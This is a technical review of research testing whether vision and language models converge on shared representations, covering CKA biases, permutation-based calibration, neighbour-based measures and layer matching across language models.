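In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis", Huh and colleagues propose that networks with different training data and objectives are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same reality behind them. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend to learn simple solutions.

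They also worked out an idealised case in which a model learns to tell events that occur together from events that don't. Under some conditions, the inner product of its activations for two events comes to equal, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of how much more often the events coincide than they would if they were independent. If each event occurs 1% of the time and both occur together 0.1% of the time, their pointwise mutual information is log 10, or 2.3. This number would be the same for a vision model and a language model, so the distance between any two events would be the same in both. The argument assumes that every image and every text fully determines the underlying event, but no caption contains that much information.

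Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by mutual k-NN on 1,000 photographs of places, and found that models that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks had more similar representations. But 61 of the 78 were small or medium-sized ResNets, many of them trained on synthetic images, so the weaker models may have differed partly because they were trained on different data.

Huh and colleagues then compared language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision transformers, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the images' captions. Better language models had higher mutual k-NN scores with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models agreed on an average of 1.6 of an input's ten nearest neighbours. They leave open whether this counts as strong agreement. They also report only a very weak trend in their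 first attempts with CKA.

### The width confound

Suppose two layers have d coordinates each, and all their activations for n inputs are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA is not zero, even though the layers are unrelated.

Each diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the inner product of an input's activation with itself, which is about d. The other entries average zero, and their squares average d. Multiplying the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives about n × d² from the diagonals and, on average, nothing from the rest. The squared size of each matrix is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the other entries. Ignoring the small effect of centring, this gives

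CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

Two unrelated layers have a CKA of 0.80 with 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, and 0.03 with 128 dimensions and 4,096 inputs. These scores are above zero only because, in both layers, each input's representation is more similar to itself than to those of other inputs. The same effect produced high CKA scores between unrelated weight matrices.

The bias also affects layers that are similar. If each coordinate of one layer has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the other, and all other correlations are zero, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated layers. Gröger and colleagues prove that in such cases the score approaches 1 as the width grows, however weak the real similarity.

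The expected chance score for mutual k-NN is the same at any width. If two models are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore also k/(n − 1). For k = 10 and n = 1,024 this is about 0.01, so the 0.16 in Huh and colleagues' experiment is about sixteen times the chance baseline.

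Trained activations are not independent random numbers, and Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that conclusions from random matrices carry over to them. A formula in Shi, Han and colleagues' *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) mostly settles this, because it holds for any activations. Averaged over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one model, CKA is exactly

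chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the two layers on these inputs. If both layers have a width of 4,096 but a participation ratio of only 25, the chance baseline for 1,024 inputs is 0.02, not 0.80. Width therefore matters only if wider models spread their variance over more directions. They seem to. Across pairs of vision transformers on the same 1,024 images, Gröger and colleagues' estimate of the score that chance could produce had a correlation of 0.88 with the pair's total width.

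Bangachev and colleagues propose another reason wider models have higher scores. They argue that more dimensions leave more room for the directions of different features, so the features interfere less and the models really become more alike. Across 30 models, the feature directions found by sparse autoencoders were closer to perpendicular in wider models. Both explanations can be right, and comparing real scores with scores computed after shuffling can separate them, because shuffling would destroy any real similarity.

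### Debiased CKA

The chance similarity in the example comes entirely from the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so leaving out the diagonals removes it. Debiased CKA does this, with small adjustments for the centring. It can be negative, and its average over all shuffles is exactly zero.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested ordinary and debiased CKA on pairs of random matrices with 1,024 rows. One matrix always had 1,024 columns, while the other had between 10 and 250,000. Ordinary CKA rose steeply with the number of columns (the formula they cite gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000), and debiased CKA stayed at zero.

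Ordinary CKA between two image classifiers and recordings of people's brains rose from layer to layer. For magnetoencephalography recordings, this rise was not evidence that deeper layers are more like the brain, because the scores were the same after shuffling and debiased CKA was zero. For functional MRI, debiased CKA was slightly above zero, so a little of the similarity was real.

Debiased CKA has a bias of its own when researchers record only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it is then too low on average, by a factor of roughly

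1 / √((1 + (D₁ − 1)/Q₁) × (1 + (D₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Here Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and D₁ and D₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. If two perfectly aligned populations each have a participation ratio of 300, and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 0.40 when it should be 1. The cause is again self-comparison, this time of neurons, because the denominator compares each population with itself and some of the products therefore include the same neuron twice. Chun and colleagues' estimator leaves these products out.

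This second correction matters for brain recordings but much less for published language models, where researchers can read every coordinate. Gröger and colleagues ran simulations in which their own method and debiased CKA gave closely matching scores, while Chun and colleagues' estimator gave higher scores, near its maximum. They attribute the gap to the estimator correcting a bias that the simulated data did not have. Another likely reason is that the estimator measures similarity over an unlimited number of coordinates. The simulated layers shared a signal and had separate noise in each coordinate, so the noise would average out over that many coordinates and leave a true score near 1.

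### The depth confound

Neither of these corrections accounts for the search over layers, in which Huh and colleagues kept only the highest score. If scores for unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would typically be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.2. A deeper model has more layers to compare, so its highest score tends to be higher even if it has nothing in common with the other model. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so their scores are not independent, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

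With enough inputs, picking the highest score from many layer pairs inflates similarity only slightly on its own. Shi and colleagues' results imply that debiased CKA for a shuffled pair of layers has a standard deviation of about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, so a search over 1,000 pairs would typically add about 0.005. The search inflates ordinary CKA more, because chance baselines differ between layers and the highest score tends to come from layers with high baselines.

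### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together with a permutation test:

1. Score every layer of one model against every layer of the other, and keep the maximum, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second model, so that each caption is paired with a random image. Score all the layers again and keep the new maximum.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times.
4. Find the threshold τ that only 5% of all these maxima, including T, exceed.
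5. Compute the calibrated score, (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below the threshold.

For a single pair of layers with a score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80, the calibrated score is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. This is the value that CKA would have with unlimited inputs in the earlier example. (In practice the threshold lies slightly above the average for shuffled inputs, so the result would be slightly lower.)

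Each repetition uses the same shuffle for all layers of the second model. This breaks the link between the two models but preserves the relationships between layers within each model. If layers 10 and 11 have nearly the same activations, their chance scores should rise and fall together. Shuffling them separately would treat them as independent attempts, which could make the threshold too high.

The threshold also has to apply to the maximum similarity across all pairs of layers, not to each pair. If two models are unrelated and each of their 1,000 layer pairs is tested at a 5% threshold, about 50 pairs would pass by chance, and the best of them would give the models a positive score. Gröger and colleagues confirmed in simulations that calibrating each pair before taking the maximum still favours deeper models. Statisticians have used thresholds on the maximum to correct for multiple comparisons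 since the 1990s.

### What remains of the trend

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison of images and captions using 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
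| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The result is evidence against a trend in CKA, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both CKA and mutual k-NN. The correlation of 0.45 is positive, though imprecise because it is based on only 12 language models.

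Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only in which inputs they place near one another. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours. Huh and colleagues' main evidence, the trend in mutual k-NN, is almost unchanged after correcting for chance similarity. Comparing video models with the same language models gave similar results.

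They add that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. The evidence for this is weaker because it comes from RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, which showed no similarity above chance for most pairs of models. If the activations have length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' method, this kernel gives two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 an RBF similarity of only 0.00005, compared with 1 for an input and itself. The measure therefore ignores nearly everything except near-duplicates and could easily miss real agreement on distances.

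### What shuffling leaves in place

A shuffled baseline represents two models with no relationship, so it is easy to exceed. If some of the images are maps and the rest are portraits, two models that can only tell maps from portraits will easily exceed it. Shuffling only within each group would show whether their representations share any finer structure. Gröger and colleagues recommend such restricted shuffles when the inputs come in clusters, because their method's statistical guarantees assume that the inputs are interchangeable.

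Shuffling also does not remove similarity that comes from structure in two networks' shared inputs. Gröger and colleagues got calibrated scores of zero for two random networks with the same inputs, but those inputs were random vectors, which probably had no strong structure for both networks to preserve.

Calibration also doesn't change CKA's emphasis on high-variance directions. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that models can share a small core even when there are many low-variance dimensions that only one model has.

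### The case for global convergence

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold tends to be close to the highest chance baseline of any pair of layers, and that pair may not be the one with the highest real score. Suppose one pair scores 0.55 with a baseline of 0.10, and another scores 0.52 with a baseline of 0.50. The maximum score is 0.55, but the threshold is about 0.50, so the calibrated score is 0.10. If the researcher had chosen the first pair in advance, the calibrated score would have been 0.50.

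Larger models can have layers with higher participation ratios, which raise their thresholds and lower their calibrated scores. In the original LLaMA series, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the activations of single models. When they calibrated CKA at fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

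This is a strong objection to ranking models by the calibrated maximum, although that maximum is still a valid test of whether two models have anything in common. The objection does not explain the result for debiased CKA, which has a baseline of zero at every pair of layers, so its threshold should be tiny and calibration should hardly matter. Yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01, which is hard to explain unless the models' debiased scores differ by only a few thousandths.

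Debiased CKA at layers chosen in advance avoids both confounds. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) used it in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* to compare the final layers of Qwen3-14B and the vision model DINOv2. Isola and Cheung also helped propose the Platonic hypothesis. They asked Qwen to imagine what each caption describes and let it write 128 tokens. Averaging Qwen's activations over the prompt gave a score of 0.184, and averaging them over the generated text gave 0.410. The two models' similarity is well above chance on a global measure, and studies that use only the caption may understate it. But a comparison of two models can't show whether similarity increases with capability.

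*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once, because mutual k-NN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure takes each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two models' trees share. After calibration, this overlap still generally rose with model capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, both the local and the global scores fell and the trends flattened.

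This result mostly reflects local similarity rather than global structure. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. About 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind, so the new measure mostly repeats mutual k-NN with k = 1. The models shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the number of these links grows with model size.

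Two models can even order all distances the same way and still have a lower CKA. Shi and colleagues analysed two training objectives in a simplified case where this happens. With one choice of settings, squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 in the first model become 0.79, 1.99 and 2.00 in the second. The order is the same, so every input keeps its neighbours, but the second model hardly distinguishes between medium and large distances. A low CKA therefore does not show that agreement stops at the nearest neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues suggest that neighbours may also match while distances differ because models detect the same attributes in an input, such as being a bridge or a tourist attraction, but weight them differently.

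It is also unclear how local the agreement is. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the mutual k-NN comparison with one million image–text pairs, still with k = 10, and the trend with language-model capability became much weaker. The scores also fell, which Shi and colleagues attribute at least partly to the change of scale, since ten neighbours are about the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but only the closest 0.001% of a million. When k grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the scores stay fairly stable. So vision and language models agree on roughly which inputs belong together, but much less on which few are closest.

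Images and captions are a hard test of convergence because a caption leaves out most of what is in the picture. Huh and colleagues found higher scores with more detailed captions, and *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that similarity still rises with capability in newer models if the captions are clean and informative. Even then, vision and language models remain far less similar to each other than models of the same type are. Two language models given the same texts should therefore be more similar than any of the model pairs used to support the Platonic hypothesis.

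## Comparing layers at the same relative depth in different language models

Two language models can be given exactly the same texts, so captions with missing information can't lower their similarity. Wolfram and Schein studied which layers of one language model most resemble which layers of another. They compared 24 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from Google, Meta, Mistral AI, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, which develops Falcon. Eight are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions. One, Falcon Mamba, is not a transformer and has no attention blocks.

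### The affinity matrix and its diagonal

Wolfram and Schein ran 2,048 web texts, mostly news articles, through 24 models and recorded the last token's activation after each layer. For each of the 276 pairs of models, they computed mutual k-NN, with k = 10, between every layer of one and every layer of the other, producing a table they call an affinity matrix. Models with 42 and 32 layers, for example, give a 42 × 32 matrix. The chance baseline is 10/2,047, or about 0.005.

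In these matrices, the high scores form a diagonal band from the corner where the two models' first layers are compared to the corner where their last layers are compared. A text therefore tends to have the same neighbours at similar depths in the two models, but different neighbours at different depths within one model.

For one text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six, but Llama's layers 10 and 30 shared none. Many of the neighbours in the two earlier layers end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Wolfram and Schein found no such surface feature to explain the neighbours in the later layers.

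The best scores were about equally high at every depth, and the band remained when the comparison used only the nearest neighbour (k = 1).

To test whether the band could be due to chance, they compared the average score inside it with the average outside. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the cells of the matrix are not independent and an ordinary t-test would be invalid. They instead used a block bootstrap, which builds a new matrix of the same size from randomly chosen 5 × 5 blocks of the original. The new matrix keeps the similarity between neighbouring cells but loses the large-scale pattern. They built 100,000 such matrices for each pair of models. The p-value is the share of these matrices in which the band stood out at least as much as in the original.

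The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with 10 × 10 blocks. The usual correction for testing many pairs is unnecessary here because the claim is that every pair has the pattern, so it would have failed if any one pair had failed the test.

### How exact the matching is

The paper describes the layers in its leading example as being at corresponding depths. That is accurate for only one of the two pairs.

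| Llama 3.1 8B layer (of 32) | Gemma 2 9B layer (of 42) | Gemma layer at equal normalised depth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (31%) | 20 (48%) | 13 |
| 30 (94%) | 40 (95%) | 39 |

The example concerns a single text, so layer 20 may not be the best match for layer 10 overall. But the statistical test also allows a lot of room. It uses what Wolfram and Schein call the generalised diagonal. If the deeper model has n layers and the shallower one has m, layer j of the shallower model may pair with any layer i of the deeper one for which

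j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

These are exactly the pairs that can occur when each layer of the shallower model gets its own partner in the deeper model and the partners come in the same order. The j − 1 layers before layer j each need an earlier partner, so the partner of layer j can't come before layer j of the deeper model. Counting back from the output gives the upper limit in the same way. Layer 10 of Llama can therefore pair with any of layers 10 to 20 of Gemma, and layer 30 with any of layers 30 to 40. Both of the paper's examples lie on the edge of the permitted region.

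The region grows quickly with the difference in depth:

| Layers in the two models | Rows admitted per column | Share of all layer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 1 | 3% |
| 42 and 32 | 11 | 26% |
| 80 and 32 | 49 | 61% |

When one model has 80 layers and the other has 32, the test still counts the first layer of the shallower model as a match for a layer 61% of the way through the deeper one. A significant result for such a pair shows mainly that the early layers of each model are unlike the late layers of the other. The test is much stricter for models of equal depth, such as the six of the 24 that have 32 layers. It therefore supports a shared order of layers in every pair, but proportional matching only in pairs with similar numbers of layers.

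Wolfram and Schein also identified the best match for each layer and report that these matches never deviate far from proportionality. This seems to conflict with their description of Llama 3.1 70B (80 layers) and Mistral 7B (32 layers), in which the early layers correspond almost one to one and the middle layers of Llama appear highly compressed in Mistral. The late layers all resemble one another, so the band is less distinct there.

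They say that layers correspond one to one for roughly the first 15 to 20 layers of models in general. Layer 15 is at 47% of Mistral's depth but 19% of Llama's, so a matched-depth comparison would pair Mistral's layer 15 with Llama's layer 37 or 38. If Mistral's layer 15 instead matches Llama's layer 15, Mistral's remaining 17 layers would have to correspond to Llama's remaining 65, about four Llama layers for each Mistral layer.

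Their explanation is that a model of any size has to parse its input, while the middle layers may do more abstract and optional work that a small model can compress. This is plausible, but they did not test what the layers do.

### Proportional, best-match and order-preserving pairs

A researcher who doesn't trust proportional matching can let the scores decide. Take a made-up affinity matrix for a model A with three layers and a model B with four:

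| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Proportional matching, rounded to whole layers, pairs A's layers with B1, B3 and B4, for an average score of 0.43. Taking the best match for each layer gives B1, B4 and B3, with an average of 0.49. Requiring the matches to be in order gives B1, B2 and B3, with an average of 0.48. The unordered matching reverses the order of two layers and scores only 0.01 higher, a difference that could easily be noise.

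For larger matrices, a short recursion finds the best ordered pairing. Let best(i, j) be the highest total score for the first i layers of the shallower model and the first j of the deeper one:

best(i, j) = the larger of best(i, j − 1) and best(i − 1, j − 1) + score(i, j)

Either layer j of the deeper model has no partner, or it is the partner of layer i.

Best matching has other problems besides crossed layers and the inflation from taking the highest of many scores. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that the pairs can depend on which model one starts from, and that some layers can be left out. In the example, B2 is not the best match for any of A's layers.

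That paper's own method matches all the layers at once and lets a layer divide its weight among several layers in the other network. It doesn't impose an order, but early layers still matched early layers and deeper ones kept their relative order. This is better evidence for a shared order than an order-preserving alignment could provide, since that would return an ordered answer even for unrelated models. The method also matched a few layers in shallow networks to many layers in deeper ones, which fits the compression that Wolfram and Schein describe.

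### Learned layer maps

*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom et al., 2026) tested rules for pairing layers by how well they help predict one model's activations from another's. The tests used seven instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which give 42 ordered source–target pairs.

The MATCHA method predicts each target layer in two steps. It takes a weighted average of all the source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and then converts the result to the target's coordinates with a small network that all layers share. Three baselines replace the learned weights with fixed ones and train the rest as before. The first sets the weights by proportional depth, the second by distance from the output, so that last layers pair with last layers, and the third by CKA scores.

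The table shows how often the real target activation closest to a predicted one came from the same prompt, out of 300 test prompts.

| Layer map | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Counting back from the output | 0.716 | 0.759 | not applicable |
| Weights from CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |
| Learned | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

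Matching layers by relative depth works fairly well here, but hardly better than matching them by their distance from the output. The two rules perform similarly partly because they give the same matches whenever the models have the same number of layers.

CKA's poor result may come more from how its scores were converted into weights than from how it ranked the layers. Sudakov and colleagues passed the scores through a softmax. Without sharpening, a softmax gives a layer with a CKA of 0.9 only 1.5 times the weight of a layer with 0.5, so each target layer receives a broad mix of all the source model's layers.

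The learned maps mostly match layers at the same relative depth, but deviate from this pattern around the middle of the network when the models have different numbers of layers. Maps that involve Gemma are less clear. The maps predict each target layer from a band of source layers, and keeping only the strongest layer in the band made the predictions much worse. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is many-to-many.

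A band would also appear if each layer had exactly one true counterpart. Neighbouring layers of the source have nearly the same activations, so the map can spread its weight over them with little effect on its predictions, and averaging several noisy copies may even improve them. The better predictions therefore show only that several source layers are useful together. Maps that changed with the prompt also did better than fixed ones, so there may be no single correct pairing for all texts.

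### How the texts affect the pattern

The band in the affinity matrices depends on the input text. Wolfram and Schein found it for web text and film reviews, but not for random strings of 100 characters. The random strings still had similar nearest neighbours in the early and late layers of different models, though not in the middle layers, because the early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters, such as "Uc". High scores alone are therefore a poor sign of shared processing, because a trivial property of the input can produce them at almost any depth.

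When one model read book passages in English and the other read German translations, the scores were lower and the band was faint. Middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late layers.

The measured effect of instruction tuning also depended on the input text. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B matched closely at all depths. On prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, their later layers were much less similar, so a comparison on web text alone would have missed most of the change.

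In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) varied the sentences more systematically, using 16 models that included BERT-like models, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They averaged the activations over all tokens and mainly used the second-to-last layer. To compare two models, they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model and computes the rank correlation between the two lists.

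In one experiment, one model processed intact sentences while the other processed altered versions. Paraphrasing lowered the correlation from 0.47 to 0.44, while randomly shuffling the words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, the shuffled sentences matched almost as well as the intact ones. This match is likely because the average of a sentence's token vectors, before any processing, doesn't depend on word order. The effect of word order then grew through the middle of the network.

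In another test, where both models read the same material, the correlation was highest for natural sentences but still 0.38 for lists of real words and 0.31 for lists of invented words. Much of the agreement between language models therefore doesn't depend on meaning.

Wu and Khosla also report that the similarity between models is much weaker for nearby sentences than for the overall arrangement of sentences. The correlation was about 0.53 for all pairs of sentences, but only 0.10 for the closest neighbours (the nearest 0.5% of the set). This appears to conflict with the high neighbour scores in Wolfram and Schein's study.

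But the scores of 0.10 and 0.53 have different chance baselines. Wu and Khosla keep a pair of sentences if it is close in either model. If the models were unrelated, a pair that is close in one would usually be far apart in the other, so the two models' distances for the selected pairs would be negatively correlated. For very small neighbourhoods, the correlation could fall to about −0.6. A score of 0.10 is well above that, and the selection rule accounts for some of the rise to 0.53.

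### Last tokens, averages and tokenisers

Studies differ in how they reduce a text to one activation per layer, and each method introduces its own artefacts. In models such as Llama and Gemma, the last token is the only position with access to the whole text. But its activation depends heavily on how the text ends, as the Twitter example and the random strings show. Differences between tokenisers matter most when studies use the last token. If one tokeniser keeps the final word whole and the other splits it into three tokens, the last-token activations in the two models' early layers start from different pieces of text. If researchers cut texts to a fixed number of tokens, the two models' inputs also end at different places.

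Averaging over all tokens reduces the influence of the ending but introduces an effect of length. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, model each token's activation as a vector μ that all tokens share plus random noise. The average over n tokens keeps μ, but the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Averages of long texts therefore lie closer to μ, and so closer to one another. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is about

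1 / √((1 + r/m) × (1 + r/n))

Here r is the average squared length of one token's noise divided by the squared length of μ. In their simulation, r is about 41, so two texts with no content in common have an expected cosine of 0.71 if each has 100 tokens and 0.42 if each has 30.

Mitra and Kumar tested the effect on 164 programming problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. Earlier work had concluded that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar measured how much closer Python was to the other languages than these were to each other, and asked whether this depended on the ratio of the solutions' token counts. In CodeLlama 7B, the standardised coefficient for this ratio was +0.86 with the cosine of averaged activations but −0.37 with CKA.

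The cosine used averages over all tokens, while CKA used unaveraged activations at only those tokens that appear in both solutions, so the choice of tokens may account for some of the reversal. CKA's resistance comes from centring, which removes μ. Mitra and Kumar attribute it partly to CKA ignoring every invertible linear map, but CKA does not ignore all such maps. They compared inputs within one model, so their coefficients don't directly measure any error in comparisons between models.

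Text length can still affect a comparison between two models when researchers apply CKA to activations averaged over each text. Many language models give the first token of every text an activation with a far larger norm than the others. Suppose the first token's activation has a norm of 1,000 in a fixed direction, and the other tokens' activations have a norm of 10 in unrelated directions. In the average over a 50-token text, the first token contributes 20 and the rest together about 1.4. In a 200-token text, they contribute 5 and about 0.7. The averages then mainly encode the length of the text, so two models with such first tokens would have a high CKA even if their other activations were unrelated.

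Researchers can leave out the first token, or compute the chance baseline by shuffling only among texts of similar length. Centring doesn't remove the first token's contribution, because that contribution varies from text to text. Debiased CKA doesn't help either, because the similarity doesn't come from finite-sample bias.

### Residual connections

As in vision transformers, residual connections keep neighbouring layers so similar that a layer in one model can match several consecutive layers in another about equally well. A high similarity score at the same relative depth therefore can't confirm that layers should be matched by relative depth. The useful evidence is how quickly the score falls as the difference in relative depth grows.

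(For comparisons within one model, the blog post *Similarity of neural networks representations* (2026) adds that the plain cosine between layers contains an offset from their uncentred average activations, and recommends CKA instead.)

Residual connections also suggest a simpler explanation of the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein interpret it as a progression of distinct arrangements that models share from layer to layer. Suppose instead that there are only two arrangements, one based on the current token and one on the prediction of the next, and that the residual stream gradually moves from the first to the second. Let a layer's activation be 1 − t parts of the first and t parts of the second, in perpendicular directions, with t rising from 0 to 1 over the depth of the model. If the two arrangements are unrelated and equally large, and both models have them, CKA between a layer with t = 0.3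 in one model and layers of the other would be:

| t in the other model | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |

This would produce a complete diagonal even if the models shared only an early and a late arrangement. The results for other inputs count against this simple account. With random strings, early and late layers agreed across models but middle layers didn't. If the middle layers were only mixtures of the two shared arrangements, they would have agreed too. The English and German passages also suggest that the middle layers contain something the early and late layers don't. So there are probably at least three stages, but the diagonal doesn't show that there are as many stages as layers.

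### Two informal comparisons from 2026

Elie's *J-space, open models* compares layers by the directions that affect a model's output rather than by their activations. It extends a 2026 Anthropic paper on a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the method measures how a small change to the residual stream changes the final layer, averaged over many texts and positions. Combining this average with the model's output matrix gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along that direction makes the token more likely.

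Elie did this for 4,096 common tokens in several open models, producing a table for each layer with one row per token, and then computed CKA between the tables. *an exploration of the j lens*, a LessWrong forum post, notes that Anthropic uses the same linear CKA to compare layers.

Two independent measurements of the same model had a CKA of about 0.997, while different models at matched depth had a CKA of around 0.5 to 0.7. The middle layers' tables have participation ratios of 200 to 600, so Shi and colleagues' formula gives a chance baseline of about 0.05 to 0.15. The similarity between different models is therefore well above chance for these layers.

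This evidence reflects how models use directions more closely than CKA between activations does, because it starts from effects on the output. But the output matrix contributes to every table. If two models give related words such as "cat" and "dog" similar output vectors, their tables will be similar for that reason, especially near the last layer. Elie also describes everything except a short personal note as "vibe coded", says that an AI model ran the experiments almost autonomously, and disclaims expertise in the field.

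The second study is a first project by someone who had spent about four weeks on interpretability research and worked alone. It used debiased CKA to compare six models from four families, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 texts. The author recorded activations at nine evenly spaced relative depths, which gives 81 layer pairs for each pair of models.

| Models | Highest score | Average of all 81 |
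|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and Pythia 1.4B | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.222 | 0.112 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Pythia 2.8B | 0.181 | 0.052 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 0.184 | 0.100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B | 0.914 | 0.605 |

The similarities between families are weak, but they are not accidental, because none of 500 shuffles matched the real scores. The author describes the similarity within the Llama family as 4 to 9 times higher. In the table, it is 4 to 5 times higher for the best layer pair and 5 to 12 times higher on average. The averages include pairs at very different depths, so they don't measure similarity at the same relative depth.

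The gap is weak evidence about model families in general, because only one of the five pairs comes from a single family and its two models are closely related. Meta made both by pruning Llama 3.1 8B and then training them to imitate larger Llama models. They also share a tokeniser. Their highest score, 0.914, came from the first layers the author recorded, where inherited token embeddings would have the most influence. A fairer test of similarity within a family would use models that one developer trained separately with the same recipe, such as Llama 2 7B and 13B.

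The low scores between families are also hard to interpret, because a few unusually long activation vectors could have caused them and the study didn't recompute the scores without them. Similarity between families peaked in the late layers and dropped sharply in the last few, whereas Wolfram and Schein's neighbour scores hardly varied with depth. In *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026), a linear map between a Qwen and a Llama model worked only near the top of the residual stream, but the test generated answers through the target model's output head, which probably favours late layers. The depths that look most alike therefore depend on the measure, and a claim that models are most similar in their middle or late layers needs support from more than one measure.

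## Experiments that change the architecture and hold the task fixed

Comparing published models can show that networks with different designs represent texts similarly, but not how much the design matters. Developers who choose a different architecture usually also change the training data, tokeniser, model size and optimiser settings. For example, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports interventions on single attention heads in published language models. Intervening on the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of decisions in models where every query head has its own key head, compared with 20% in models where query heads share key heads. The paper attributes the gap to the attention design, but the two groups of models also differ in their training.

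A hybrid model avoids part of this problem because it contains two architectures. Jamba2 alternates transformer layers with Mamba layers, which replace attention with a running summary of the text so far. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) reports that Jamba2's activations spread evenly over many directions in one type of layer and concentrate in a few in the other. Both types had the same data, tokeniser and optimiser, so none of these can explain the difference. But a hybrid can't show what either type of layer would learn on its own.

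Researchers have more control when they train new models, though some differences remain. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) compares how four architectures represent numbers after training with the same context length and optimiser. Not counting token embeddings, the transformer has 189 million parameters and the LSTM, an older type of network, has 101 million. The Mamba-2 model has almost as many parameters as the transformer, but it has 28 layers and the transformer has 12.

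### Small networks on five tasks

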